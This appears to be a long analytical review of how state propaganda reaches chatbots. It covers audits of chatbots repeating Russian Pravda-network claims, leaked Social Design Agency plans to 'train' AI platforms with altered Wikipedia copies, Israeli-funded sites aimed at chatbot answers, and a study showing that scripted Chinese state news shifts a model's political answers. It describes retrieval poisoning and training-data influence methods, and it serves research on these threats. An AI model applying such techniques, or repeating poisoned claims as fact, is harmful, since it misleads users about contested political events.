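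Voids also occur in languages with few news sites. Sadeghi reports that testing by the *Times* of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic and the Nordic languages. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Russian state sources appeared in 9 to 12 of the 60 answers in each of the four languages other than English. All five languages have large news industries, so the two results are compatible.

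### The 2026 audits

Demos tested chatbots on harder material, taking 50 claims from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice and writing prompts about them in English, French and German. The foundation calls itself a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and both the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. Nilsson-Julien (2026), in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*, uses Miller's word "lurid" for the claims. One was that Ukraine was processing the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

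The researchers collected 3,000 answers from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI. Of these, 52% rejected or debunked the claim, 16.6% endorsed it or treated the foundation's reporting as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the reader that the source was under sanctions. Answers in the last group did not necessarily accept the false claim, so the last two figures cannot be added to give the share of answers that repeated propaganda.

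The choice of models limits how far the result applies to ordinary users. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the researchers had tested a model it had since retired, which was available only to developers and not in ChatGPT. That model, GPT-4.1 mini, had cited the foundation as evidence for the story about meat. Mistral likewise distinguished the raw model in the study from its finished assistant. The Google model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Alyukov and colleagues had tested 15 months before Demos published. However, other companies build products on developer versions of models, so failures in those versions can still reach the public.

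Demos also argued that the foundation had set up its pages for AI systems. *AI Manipulation* (Miller, 2026) reports that 98% of the pages the researchers checked allowed AI crawlers to extract unlimited text. But flyingpenguin points out that a common WordPress plugin automatically adds the instruction that allows this, and that the same instruction appears on Demos's own page about the report. The instruction is no better evidence of a plan than the sitemap on a Pravda site.

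The Global Disinformation Index found by far the highest rates of repetition. It looked for claims that Kremlin-aligned sites were promoting and mainstream outlets had barely covered, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them with web search available. Each model gave 128 answers about contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70% of them and Mistral in 71%.

One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. Claude replied that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture, but that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. This counted as repeating the claim, although a careful journalist might write much the same. When the researchers asked Mistral the question eight times, its answers ranged from finding no evidence of a capture to stating it as fact, so an auditor who asked only once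 could have recorded any of these.

The index published a finer breakdown that changes the picture considerably.

| How the model handled the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it in any form, share of all 128 answers | 70% | 71% |
| Presented it as true, share of the answers that repeated it | 28% | 48% |
| Flagged or contradicted it, share of the answers that repeated it | 60% | 20% |
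| Presented it as true, share of all 128 answers | about 20% | about 34% |

The models look equally unreliable in the top row, but Mistral misled readers much more often. The rates in the bottom row are a better measure of harm, and they are still high. They apply to subjects the researchers picked because good sources were missing.

The index then tested a remedy on Claude by blocking 191 propaganda sites from its searches. Those sites turned up in 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist and in one with it. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim was similar, 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking has no effect. NewsGuard had noticed something similar in May 2025, when some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated the same stories from other Russian sources. Blocking a domain may not help much if the claim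 has already spread to sites not on the list.

To avoid relying on a few hand-picked questions, Greene and Shapiro used software to write 6,000, some based on Kremlin propaganda and others on news reports about Ukraine. They put these to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers, about three per question from each model. When a question concerned a narrative the Kremlin was promoting, fewer than 10% of answers supported that narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. Of the answers that presented the Kremlin's view, more than half also cast doubt on it. The models sometimes cited Pravda sites but cited reliable news outlets far more often.

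This is the best available estimate of how often leading models fail on the subject as a whole. It is consistent with the Global Disinformation Index's results, because an average over thousands of topics can be low while the rate on a few obscure ones is very high. How the models ranked also depended on the measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected Kremlin views, and ChatGPT rarely sided with those views.

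### How wording and topic change the result

Maristany de las Casas measured the effect of wording by writing three questions on each topic. On recruitment, for example, a neutral question asked whether Ukraine was having trouble finding soldiers, and a biased one asked when it would surrender because of its recruitment problems. A third, labelled malicious, was written as if by a journalist and asked for examples of men being forced off the street into the army. Across all topics, the share of answers with a Russian state source rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for malicious ones. Part of the rise may be because several of the malicious questions asked for sources or lists, while the neutral ones did not.

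The topic mattered too. Nearly a quarter of answers about recruitment cited a Russian state source, while questions about refugees drew the fewest.

An invented example, including the figures below, shows how such differences add up. Suppose an auditor tests one chatbot on the false story that the defenders of a railway bridge blew it up themselves, and collects 100 answers to each version of the question.

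| Question | What the auditor counts | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| "Who blew up the railway bridge?" | Blaming the defenders | 3 |
| "Why did the defenders blow up their own bridge?" | Blaming the defenders | 7 |
| "Why did Captain Orlenko take a bribe to blow up the bridge?" | Stating that Orlenko took the bribe | 20 |
| "Why did Captain Orlenko take a bribe to blow up the bridge?" | Any mention of the bribe, even as an unconfirmed Russian claim | 70 |

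The chatbot is the same in every row. The question in the second row assumes that the story is true. The third row adds an invented officer who appears only on propaganda sites, so a search finds nothing to contradict the story. The last row changes only the scoring.

Each step in the example is about as large as one in a real audit. Slanted wording doubled the rate of Russian sources in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test. Obscure topics raised the share of answers with Pravda links from zero to about one in eight in the test by Alyukov and colleagues. The scoring rule alone accounts for the difference between 20% and 70% for Claude. Two of those comparisons concern links, not false statements, so the example shows only how such choices can change a result. But an auditor could honestly report either 3% or 70%, and a newspaper could print either figure under the headline "chatbots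 repeat Russian propaganda".

### Retrieval and training

These audits mostly measure what chatbots retrieve when answering, rather than what they learned in training. Seven of the ten chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited Pravda articles directly, according to Nukta's *Russian disinformation infects AI*, which suggests that they had looked the articles up. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data". Press coverage soon blurred this distinction. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reported that the articles had entered the training data, a claim the audit had not tested.

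The dates also suggest that chatbots retrieved the claims from the web rather than learned them in training, because Common Crawl had saved almost nothing from the network's main English site before 2025. A recent American case left only thirteen days, which is hardly enough to train and release a new model. On 20 October 2026, a fake video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. By 2 November, the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* had reported that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the Russia-linked video.

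Miller makes the same distinction for the Demos audit. The report calls the problem "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for a model's use of search results. Miller says that it works on the live web without changing the model. flyingpenguin objects that the researchers never checked this, and that the models might have reproduced the stories from their training data. The answers contained 437 different links to the foundation's material, which is good evidence that search supplied much of it, but the objection holds for answers without a link.

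However, an answer without links may still come from a web search rather than the model's memory. The Global Disinformation Index found that Claude had two ways of searching the web and only one produced citations, so the researchers had to read the text of each answer to work out its sources. Gemini's 14 false answers in the test by Alyukov and colleagues are ambiguous for the same reason. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them on sites outside the Pravda network, or accepted the premise of a question it could not answer.

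Some auditors have chosen not to test whether a foreign power has poisoned training data or groomed a model. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, counted only citations in its March audit (FDD, 2026) because such testing is so difficult. Maristany de las Casas writes that outsiders have too little access to data to tell whether grooming is happening on a large scale.

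To tell whether a false claim came from web search or from training, a researcher would have to ask the same model the same questions with web search switched off. Any false answer would then come from the model's weights, but it could still be a guess, or a claim the model had learned from RT years before the Pravda sites existed. Tracing a false answer to a particular campaign requires evidence about the training text and a comparison with a model trained without that text.

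## Leaked Russian plans and other government-funded sites aimed at chatbots

Evidence of what the people behind a propaganda site wanted has to come from what they have said and written, because chatbot answers can't establish intent. The Russian evidence includes one propagandist's remarks at a meeting in Moscow and leaked planning files, and the Israeli evidence includes signed contracts. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law, requires firms that try to influence Americans for a foreign government to file their agreements with the Justice Department.

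### Dougan's remarks in Moscow

John Mark Dougan, a former Florida deputy sheriff, told a Moscow roundtable on 27 January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could change "worldwide AI". Sadeghi and Blachez quoted him in NewsGuard's audit that March, apparently the first report of his remarks. They describe the event as a conference of Russian officials and note that Russian media posted it on YouTube.

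Dougan argued that a story would affect "future AI" more if it spread through more varied channels, which sounds like LLM grooming. But he also complained that no existing model was good at amplifying Russian news, because developers had trained them all on Western media, and he called for training "from the Russian perspective". Russia could do that by building its own model, without tampering with other developers' training data. Vladimir Putin had made a similar complaint about Western models in November 2023, when he promised more resources for Russian AI research.

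Dougan had experience with what he was recommending. NewsGuard has linked him to 171 websites posing as local news outlets and to at least 32 false stories, and Microsoft calls the wider operation Storm-1516. Chatbots had repeated some of his stories in NewsGuard's 2024 audit, so he had some reason to think the method worked. However, he does not mention that audit or any research paper in his quoted remarks, and the remarks do not show that the officials took his advice.

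### The Social Design Agency leak

In May 2026, anonymous hackers published documents that they said came from the network of the Social Design Agency (SDA), the Moscow firm behind the Doppelgänger campaign. The Armenian group Fact Investigation Platform reported on them first, and JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia's hybrid attacks against Armenia* summarises its findings in English. A week later, Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky (2026) published a longer investigation, *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West*. In June, Baker and Bengani described 73 files for Bloomberg, which contain material from May 2023 to April 2026.

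Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026) warned that anonymous hackers can mix forgeries with real documents, though it thought the files were probably real. Most of the files carry no SDA logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they believed the files because the content and style resembled SDA documents that became public in 2024. Thomas Rid, a Johns Hopkins political scientist who studies disinformation, also assumes the leak is genuine, according to osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*.

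Bloomberg also checked the files against historical internet records. The files include screenshots of a system for managing websites, and the records confirmed that all 42 sites in the screenshots had existed. Nearly all shared one Russian server address, which also appears in the documents. Laine and colleagues also found previously unpublished photographs of the severed pigs' heads that Russian-directed operatives left outside mosques around Paris in September 2025. The photographs were taken before the operatives distributed the heads.

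An outsider would find it very hard to forge all of this. But the checks do not authenticate every plan in the leak, and Laine and colleagues caution that many files have no clear author. Some may have come from the Russian presidential administration rather than the agency.

The chats show the two working closely together. Sofia Zakharova, an official in the administration, discussed projects and funding, and in July 2024 wrote that "we" were waiting for approval from "SVK", the initials of Sergei Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. Nobody has published comparable evidence of who directs TigerWeb, the company behind the Pravda network.

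### The Wikipedia copies

A file called "Projects 2026" lists eight projects with monthly targets. An English translation, *Projects 2026*, is on a blog that carries the name of the exiled Russian opposition figure Mikhail Khodorkovsky. Two of the projects are "self-populating knowledge bases", copies of Wikipedia that the operators could alter. The database for Germany already held more than 200,000 pages, and the one for Armenia more than 50,000.

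The two projects had the same monthly targets:

- edit 100 articles and make 100 images for them;
- promote the edited articles in search engines, with a target of 200;
- "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles, with a target of 500.

The search promotion was to use "behavioral factors", which probably means simulated clicks and visits that make a page look popular.

At 100 articles a month, editing the whole Armenian database would take more than 40 years, and the German one more than 160. The operators evidently meant to leave most pages unchanged and hide a few altered ones among them. According to Bloomberg, a separate proposal for Armenia called for editors to identify the most-read pages and then insert their own links and blocks of text. One page would falsely accuse a leading politician of crimes.

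This design suits search engines better than model training, because developers who remove near-copies from their data would discard most of a cloned Wikipedia, perhaps including the lightly edited articles.

Some press accounts make the project sound larger than it was. JAMnews reports a goal of more than 50,000 cloned websites, but the figure in the translated file is 50,000 pages. Media.am describes all 50,000 as edited. Bloomberg reported that the German project had created 200,000 web pages, but in the translation they are pages in a database, and the operators were still assembling the content.

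### What "train" could mean

Only developers can adjust the weights of ChatGPT or Gemini, so the agency could not train them in the usual sense. It could publish articles and wait for crawlers to collect them, but staff could not count 500 successes each month.

A monthly quota suggests tasks that people or simple software could complete and report. Staff might paste the articles into chatbots, ask questions about them and rate the answers, hoping developers would later train on the feedback, as in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. Staff might also ask chatbots with web search to read the pages, but this would affect little beyond that one conversation.

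The Fact Investigation Platform apparently saw the plan mainly as search manipulation. According to JAMnews' summary, the operators wanted to raise selected pages in search results so that systems such as ChatGPT would answer questions about politicians in line with Kremlin interests. This method would influence chatbots through retrieval, whatever the agency called it.

The translated file does not name the six platforms or explain what the figure of 500 counts. The 500 cannot be new articles, because the target for those was 100. A firm that reports to a paying client also has an incentive to list activities that sound modern and are hard to check.

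### What the agency carried out

Bloomberg found three Wikipedia-style sites about Armenia at a single server address, all registered in January 2026. The sites copied their pages from Russian-language Wikipedia, but the article on the Armenian diaspora seems to have lost its references to the breakup of the Soviet Union. The company hosting one site had an office in Turkey. This fits the Armenia proposal, which called for Turkish hosting to conceal the Russian role and, according to Media.am, to mislead any investigators into suspecting Turkey.

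The evidence for a link to the SDA is circumstantial but fairly good. A media group that works with the agency credited pictures on its own sites to one of the three copies, although the same pictures were available elsewhere. The hosting provider suspended all three copies on 9 June, two days after Armenia's parliamentary election. Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan, the main target of the agency's stories, won the election decisively.

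The proposal forecast 5,000 visitors a day within three months. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, told Bloomberg that copies of Wikipedia rarely last because they lack the editors to keep them up to date. That is a good reason to doubt the sites would have attracted readers, though search engines or crawlers might still have found them.

For Germany, the file lists working servers and a growing database but does not name a site, and Bloomberg did not report finding one. Neither Bloomberg nor Laine and colleagues describe a chatbot that learned from the copies or cited them. The agency's assessments, as the reporters describe them, counted social media views. One gave a figure of 10.6 million views for a false story that Pashinyan had bought a French villa; 2 million of those views came from posts by 17 of the agency's contractors.

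No published account of the leak mentions a file or chat that cites research on data poisoning. The phrase "data poisoning" appears in Bloomberg's article, but it comes from Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official the reporters interviewed. The translated file relies on search optimisation but cites no guide to it. The agency's case studies record press coverage and fact-checks of its fake stories, but the reporters describe no case study that discusses watchdogs' audits of chatbots.

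This is weak evidence that the agency had not read the research. The reporters had little reason to look for citations, they described only some of the files, and few people would cite research in a list of monthly targets.

### The International Burke Institute

The SDA's plans also include fake research institutes. "Projects 2026" called for a think-tank site in four languages, with each version publishing 50 rewritten reports a month from respected institutions. One site in the leak, the World Center for Strategic Studies, summarised a paper presented at a French institute and added a conclusion, absent from the original, that Europe faced a political and economic crisis.

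OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a similar operation around the International Burke Institute, which presents itself as a community of experts based in Israel. OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia. Their users asked ChatGPT in Russian to write social media posts, mostly in English, promoting the institute, and told it to hide any sign that the writers were Russian.

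The institute's website claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to named experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names. A paper on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist. The site also published a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia and referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", apparently a machine translation of the Russian word for traffic light.

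OpenAI's report contains no evidence that the operators were trying to influence chatbots. They used ChatGPT as a writing tool, and most of their posts got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. The closest evidence of an attempt to influence training data comes from Meta, which took down related activity on Facebook and Instagram. According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic hosting sites. Developers train on academic papers, so this could work as data poisoning, but wanting to impress human readers would explain it just as well.

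OpenAI did not attribute the operation to the Russian state or to the SDA. It found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the Burke Institute, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators. According to JAMnews, the leaked SDA files include a price of 1.5 million roubles a month for running a "research" centre in Israel, but OpenAI does not link this to the institute. The Jerusalem Post reported that the institute denies any part in foreign information operations and says it publishes original research and credits its sources.

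### Israel's declared contracts

In August 2025, the Israeli government signed a contract with Clock Tower X, an American consultancy, that is much more explicit about chatbots than anything quoted from Dougan or the SDA. According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, the contract requires websites and content that deliver "framing results on GPT conversations". Brad Parscale, a former Trump campaign manager who runs the company, confirmed to the newspaper that the sites were meant to influence search engines and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. He defended the work as correcting false claims by Iran and pointed out that the company had disclosed all of it.

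Clock Tower X set up at least 11 sites with separate names and subjects, including Israeli technology, international law and fact-checking. Each has a notice saying that the company runs it on behalf of the State of Israel.

The contract began at $1.5 million a month. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X (2026) listed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, or $31.5 million in all, through the advertising group Havas. It described the payments as "digital advertising" for a national campaign against antisemitism. The earlier contract also covered at least 50 million advertising impressions a month and messages on a conservative media network, so the totals don't reliably indicate how much Israel spent on influencing chatbots.

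It is unclear how well the sites worked. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite them. But according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots*, the news outlet Drop Site found in July 2026 that several chatbots, particularly Copilot and Gemini, had been "successfully trained" on the sites' data, and that others often cited them. Responsible Statecraft gives no separate evidence for the claim about training.

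The second Israeli-funded project, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, began publishing in August 2026. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* describes a site full of unsigned reports whose headlines are questions, such as whether there is a policy of starvation in Gaza. The institute released more than 30 reports on each of two consecutive days that month, according to The Jerusalem Post. 404 Media and Responsible Statecraft ran 15 of the reports through AI-detection programs, which judged all of them machine-written. Such programs make mistakes, but they are probably not wrong about all 15 reports.

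The site has an llms.txt file, which helps language models find and read its content. Its tables of statistics and headlines phrased as questions also suit chatbots, though they could equally be meant for search engines. The best evidence that the site is meant to influence chatbots is that Piro, the New York firm that distributes the reports, sells a service for influencing chatbot answers. Piro's co-founder, Daniel Rosenberg, told Politico that the firm's work for Israel was to put accurate facts on the public record and counter misinformation.

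Piro's filings do not mention chatbots. The contract attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* (2026) is a $900,000 order for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot", including $400,000 for video production. A $100,000 order followed in July for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative" on behalf of Israel's foreign ministry, a description that seems to fit Hanover better. The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings do not show that either sum was only for the institute, so headlines about a million-dollar fake think tank would overstate the evidence.

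Hanover's reports reached some chatbots within days. ChatGPT cited them in tests by Politico, and Perplexity relied heavily on them when The Jerusalem Post asked whether the Israeli army was the most moral army. Gemini and Claude did not cite them. The Post's question was almost identical to a Hanover headline, so its test was close to a best case for the site.

For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the Hanover Institute for Public Policy also tested ChatGPT and Reddit's search with 20 questions about the Rothschild conspiracy theory. ChatGPT rejected the theory every time, while Reddit's results supported it by about seven to one.

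Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that they had never heard of a foreign or domestic lobbying interest manipulating search results in this way. This suggests that such contracts are new or rare, but other governments may have undisclosed ones, since some of their agents illegally fail to register.

### Know-how from marketing

Businesses want chatbots to recommend their products, and an industry has emerged to help them. Its work, often called "generative engine optimisation", adapts search engine optimisation to chatbots that can search the web.

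Piro calls its version "AI Story Optimization". 404 Media reports that the company ranks the sources chatbots draw on, including Reddit threads, video transcripts, reviews and forums, by how much each one affects what chatbots say about a client. It then finds where the client's story is thin, inconsistent or missing and strengthens it. For a political client, a missing story is much the same as a data void.

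Rosenberg wrote on LinkedIn that Piro had spent months "reverse-engineering" how chatbots compose their answers and had looked for technical experts to help. The quoted posts do not mention academic research. Because they are advertisements, they are better evidence of what Piro was selling than of whether it worked. But they show that a government could buy this expertise from a marketing firm instead of working it out from papers on data poisoning.

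### Disclosure and accuracy

| Operation | Sponsor disclosed? | Content | Evidence of aiming at chatbots | Reported use by chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDA's Wikipedia copies | No | Copied pages with planned propaganda edits | Leaked targets for "training" | None |
| International Burke Institute | No | Copied papers and a pro-Russian index | None from OpenAI | None |
| Clock Tower X sites | Yes | Pro-Israel articles and fact-checks | Contract and Parscale's confirmation | Conflicting reports |
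| Hanover Institute | Yes | Unsigned reports with real sources | Site design and Piro's business | ChatGPT and Perplexity |

The Israeli projects differ from the Russian ones in important ways. Hanover names its funder and declines to call itself independent or neutral. It cites real sources, and some of its reports undercut Israeli government arguments. One calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, though Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted it. The SDA, by contrast, planned to hide its role and accuse a politician of made-up crimes.

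Accurate facts can still mislead through selection and framing. In its report on starvation in Gaza, Hanover treats six documents from five organisations as "a count of assertions" and argues that a seventh would add nothing because each organisation applied its own threshold. This argument encourages readers to discount the agreement between the documents, though it is fair to point out that none of them is a court ruling. Most of the audits in the previous section would miss this kind of influence because they count false claims.

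Disclosure may also not reach chatbot users. Hanover puts its notice at the bottom of every page, where extraction software would usually remove it before training. A chatbot that retrieves the page can also omit the notice, and Responsible Statecraft reports that chatbots often cite Parscale's sites without mentioning Israel's role. Developers could add the label themselves, because the Justice Department's public register identifies the firms and their sites. They had no such list for the SDA's copies of Wikipedia, which journalists traced only after the leak.

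## State media already in the training data

The contractors behind the Russian and Israeli sites were trying to get new text to chatbots. Governments that control their national press have published far more text for decades, mostly for their own citizens, and developers have collected it along with the rest of the web. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) reports six linked studies that test for the effects of this text, with China as the main case and a comparison of 37 other countries.

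The researchers studied state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government has scripted or curated, regardless of who publishes it. They used two collections of articles. The first held 530,694 articles from 2012 to 2022 that members of the team had earlier traced to government scripts, mainly from the Communist Party's Publicity Department. Both party and commercial newspapers had printed such articles. The second held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought and carries approved news.

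### Party phrases in Chinese web text

The team first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset of cleaned, deduplicated text from Common Crawl. They compared its 189 million Chinese documents with the two collections and counted a match when two documents shared enough five-word sequences. To check the threshold, two assistants read pairs of documents just above it. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one document had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

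More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, matched. The rate was similar for documents that mentioned football or the weather. For documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, it ranged from 3.3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. These higher rates matter more for a model's answers about Chinese politics.

Most of the matching pages shared only a passage or two with state articles, often alongside several other kinds of content. Only 12% came from a known Chinese government or news site, and the ten sites with the most matches included those of a biotech company and a machine manufacturer, as well as a site for reading fiction. This helps explain why so much state text remained after duplicates were removed, since a filter that discards near-copies of an article will keep a different page that quotes one paragraph of it.

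Waight and colleagues note that the 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. That comparison may understate Wikipedia's presence, because the dataset's makers could have kept a copy of an article from another site and dropped the original. When the researchers matched Wikipedia's text in the same way as the state text, the ratio fell to 12.

### Phrases that commercial models completed from memory

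OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested what the companies' models had memorised, much as DFRLab did with Llama 3.1 and the RT article. They picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of state-coordinated text and gave five models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often.

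Memorisation explains the models' ability to finish party slogans better than the slogans' formulaic wording, which might let any model that knows Chinese guess the endings. The researchers counted how many different endings each opening had in a sample of CulturaX. Only about 6% of the openings of state-coordinated phrases had a single ending, compared with 44% for ordinary phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess.

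The team also tried three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. At least one model came close to reproducing 37 of the passages. One reported Xi's message of condolence to Lebanon after the Beirut explosion of August 2020. This is weaker evidence that a model had seen that particular article, since Xi's message to Russia after a fatal plane fire in Moscow uses almost the same sentences. But a model could only have learned the formula from official text or from pages that copied it.

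### Training a model on scripted news

To find out whether state text also changes a model's answers, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters. It had seen very little Chinese, so they could be fairly sure that any change came from the text they added. They trained separate copies of the model on three kinds of Chinese text:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
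- unscripted articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- ordinary web pages from CulturaX, without the documents that overlapped with state-coordinated text.

Every copy then went through the same short post-training in English, and the researchers asked each one 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a Llama model that had received only the post-training, and picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the newly trained model's answer about half the time. It picked the answer from the model further trained on 6,400 scripted articles almost 80% of the time. This percentage does not measure how much more favourable the answers were.

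All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable. Scripted news had the largest effect, followed by unscripted news and then ordinary web pages. In one example, the models were asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy. The original model answered that it was, as did the copy trained on 64,000 web pages. The copy trained on unscripted news answered that it was not and described the political system as a hybrid, while the copy trained on scripted news described China as a democratic country. Scripted news also changed answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with simplified Chinese, and had smaller effects in less closely related languages.

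This is the only one of the six studies in which the researchers changed the training text and measured the result, so it provides the only direct causal evidence. They replicated it with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. However, the design made a large effect more likely, because each model saw only one kind of text during the added training and saw it last, when new material tends to have the most influence. A commercial developer would mix the same articles into trillions of other tokens. The effect also shrank when the researchers did the post-training in Chinese instead of English. The experiment shows that scripted news can shift a model's political answers, but it does not measure how far such news has shifted ChatGPT's or Claude's.

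### The same questions in Chinese and English

If state-coordinated text has influenced commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese, the language of most of that text. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated the answers so nine assistants could compare each pair in a single language, without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

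The researchers then used language models as judges, which let them test more systems on more questions.

| Model | Answer to the Chinese prompt judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company had the larger gap, so better models had not made the problem go away.

The pattern also appeared with 952 questions from real users that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party, most of them from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers estimated that only about 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations concerned Chinese politics. In nearly half of the political conversations they examined, the user wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, so favourable wording could end up in text that people hand in or publish.

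The researchers varied only the language of the question, so they can attribute the difference in the answers to language, but this test can't show why language had that effect. People may write more warmly about their own country whether or not a government tells them to. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favourable. Companies may also post-train their models differently in different languages. But national pride does not easily explain why several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea when asked in Chinese. The foreign policy line of China's state media would explain that better.

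### Press freedom in 37 countries

The last of the six studies tested whether the pattern held outside China. The researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, so that one country's media would supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom index.

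The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its institutions and leaders when asked in its own language rather than in English. For countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the national language. Comparing with Spanish or Chinese instead of English made little difference. The pattern mostly disappeared when the questions were about the United States, so the models were not simply more positive about everything in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

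This evidence is correlational. Countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and the index also reflects factors, such as journalists' safety, that have no direct connection with training data. India and Turkmenistan are both in the index's lowest category, although their media are very different. The comparison is most useful as a check on the Chinese results, because its outcome is what we would expect from them.

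Waight and colleagues ran most of their tests on commercial models between late 2023 and early 2025, so the results describe older models. For a companion website, they repeated three of the studies on the newest models available when the paper came out. The correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89 across 38 countries, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every model still answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state-coordinated phrases from memory, as expected of larger models. The researchers did not repeat the training experiment, so the causal evidence still comes from two small Llama models.

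One of the newer models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was strongly favourable to China in both languages. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and the Chinese government can regulate its models directly. The model's results are therefore weaker evidence of the influence of web text than the American models' results.

### Influence without a poisoning technique

Waight and colleagues believe that the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional, and the dates support them. Their collection of scripted newspaper articles ends in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year, so the officials who wrote the scripts were writing for Chinese newspaper readers and can hardly have had chatbots in mind.

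The researchers expect an institution to influence models most if it publishes a great deal, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and used mostly in one country. Such influence doesn't require bad intentions. In a smaller study of national vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies influence models in the same way.

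A government that controls the press can also delete accurate writing from the country's websites or stop people from publishing it, whereas a company such as TigerWeb can only try to outnumber it. Waight and colleagues describe censorship as part of the mechanism, but the Llama experiment only added state text, so nobody knows how much the removal of criticism contributes.

State influence through training data is better documented for ordinary publishing and censorship than for any campaign aimed at chatbots. Investigators have found the Pravda network's articles in Common Crawl but have not shown that training on them changed a commercial model. Researchers have found Chinese state-coordinated text in a finished training dataset, prompted commercial models to complete it from memory, changed a model's answers by training on it, and seen the expected pattern in commercial models' answers.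 The officials and editors who produced this text did not need trigger phrases, expired domains or well-timed Wikipedia edits.

The influence may become deliberate. Waight and colleagues worry that their findings give governments a reason to publish more, and state outlets are well placed to do so. They seldom use paywalls, because they don't depend on readers' money, while independent newspapers increasingly charge for access or sue to keep their work out of training data.

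### Independent outlets leave the English data

A dataset released in October 2026 lets researchers track state media in training data over time. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb, a large English dataset of filtered Common Crawl pages, and FineWeb2, its multilingual counterpart. Their definition of state media includes public broadcasters such as the BBC, so they used ratings from State Media Monitor, a database of such outlets, to separate editorially independent outlets from government-controlled ones.

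State media of both kinds fell from 0.36% of pages in the English web data in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of state media pages from controlled outlets rose from 39% to 93%.

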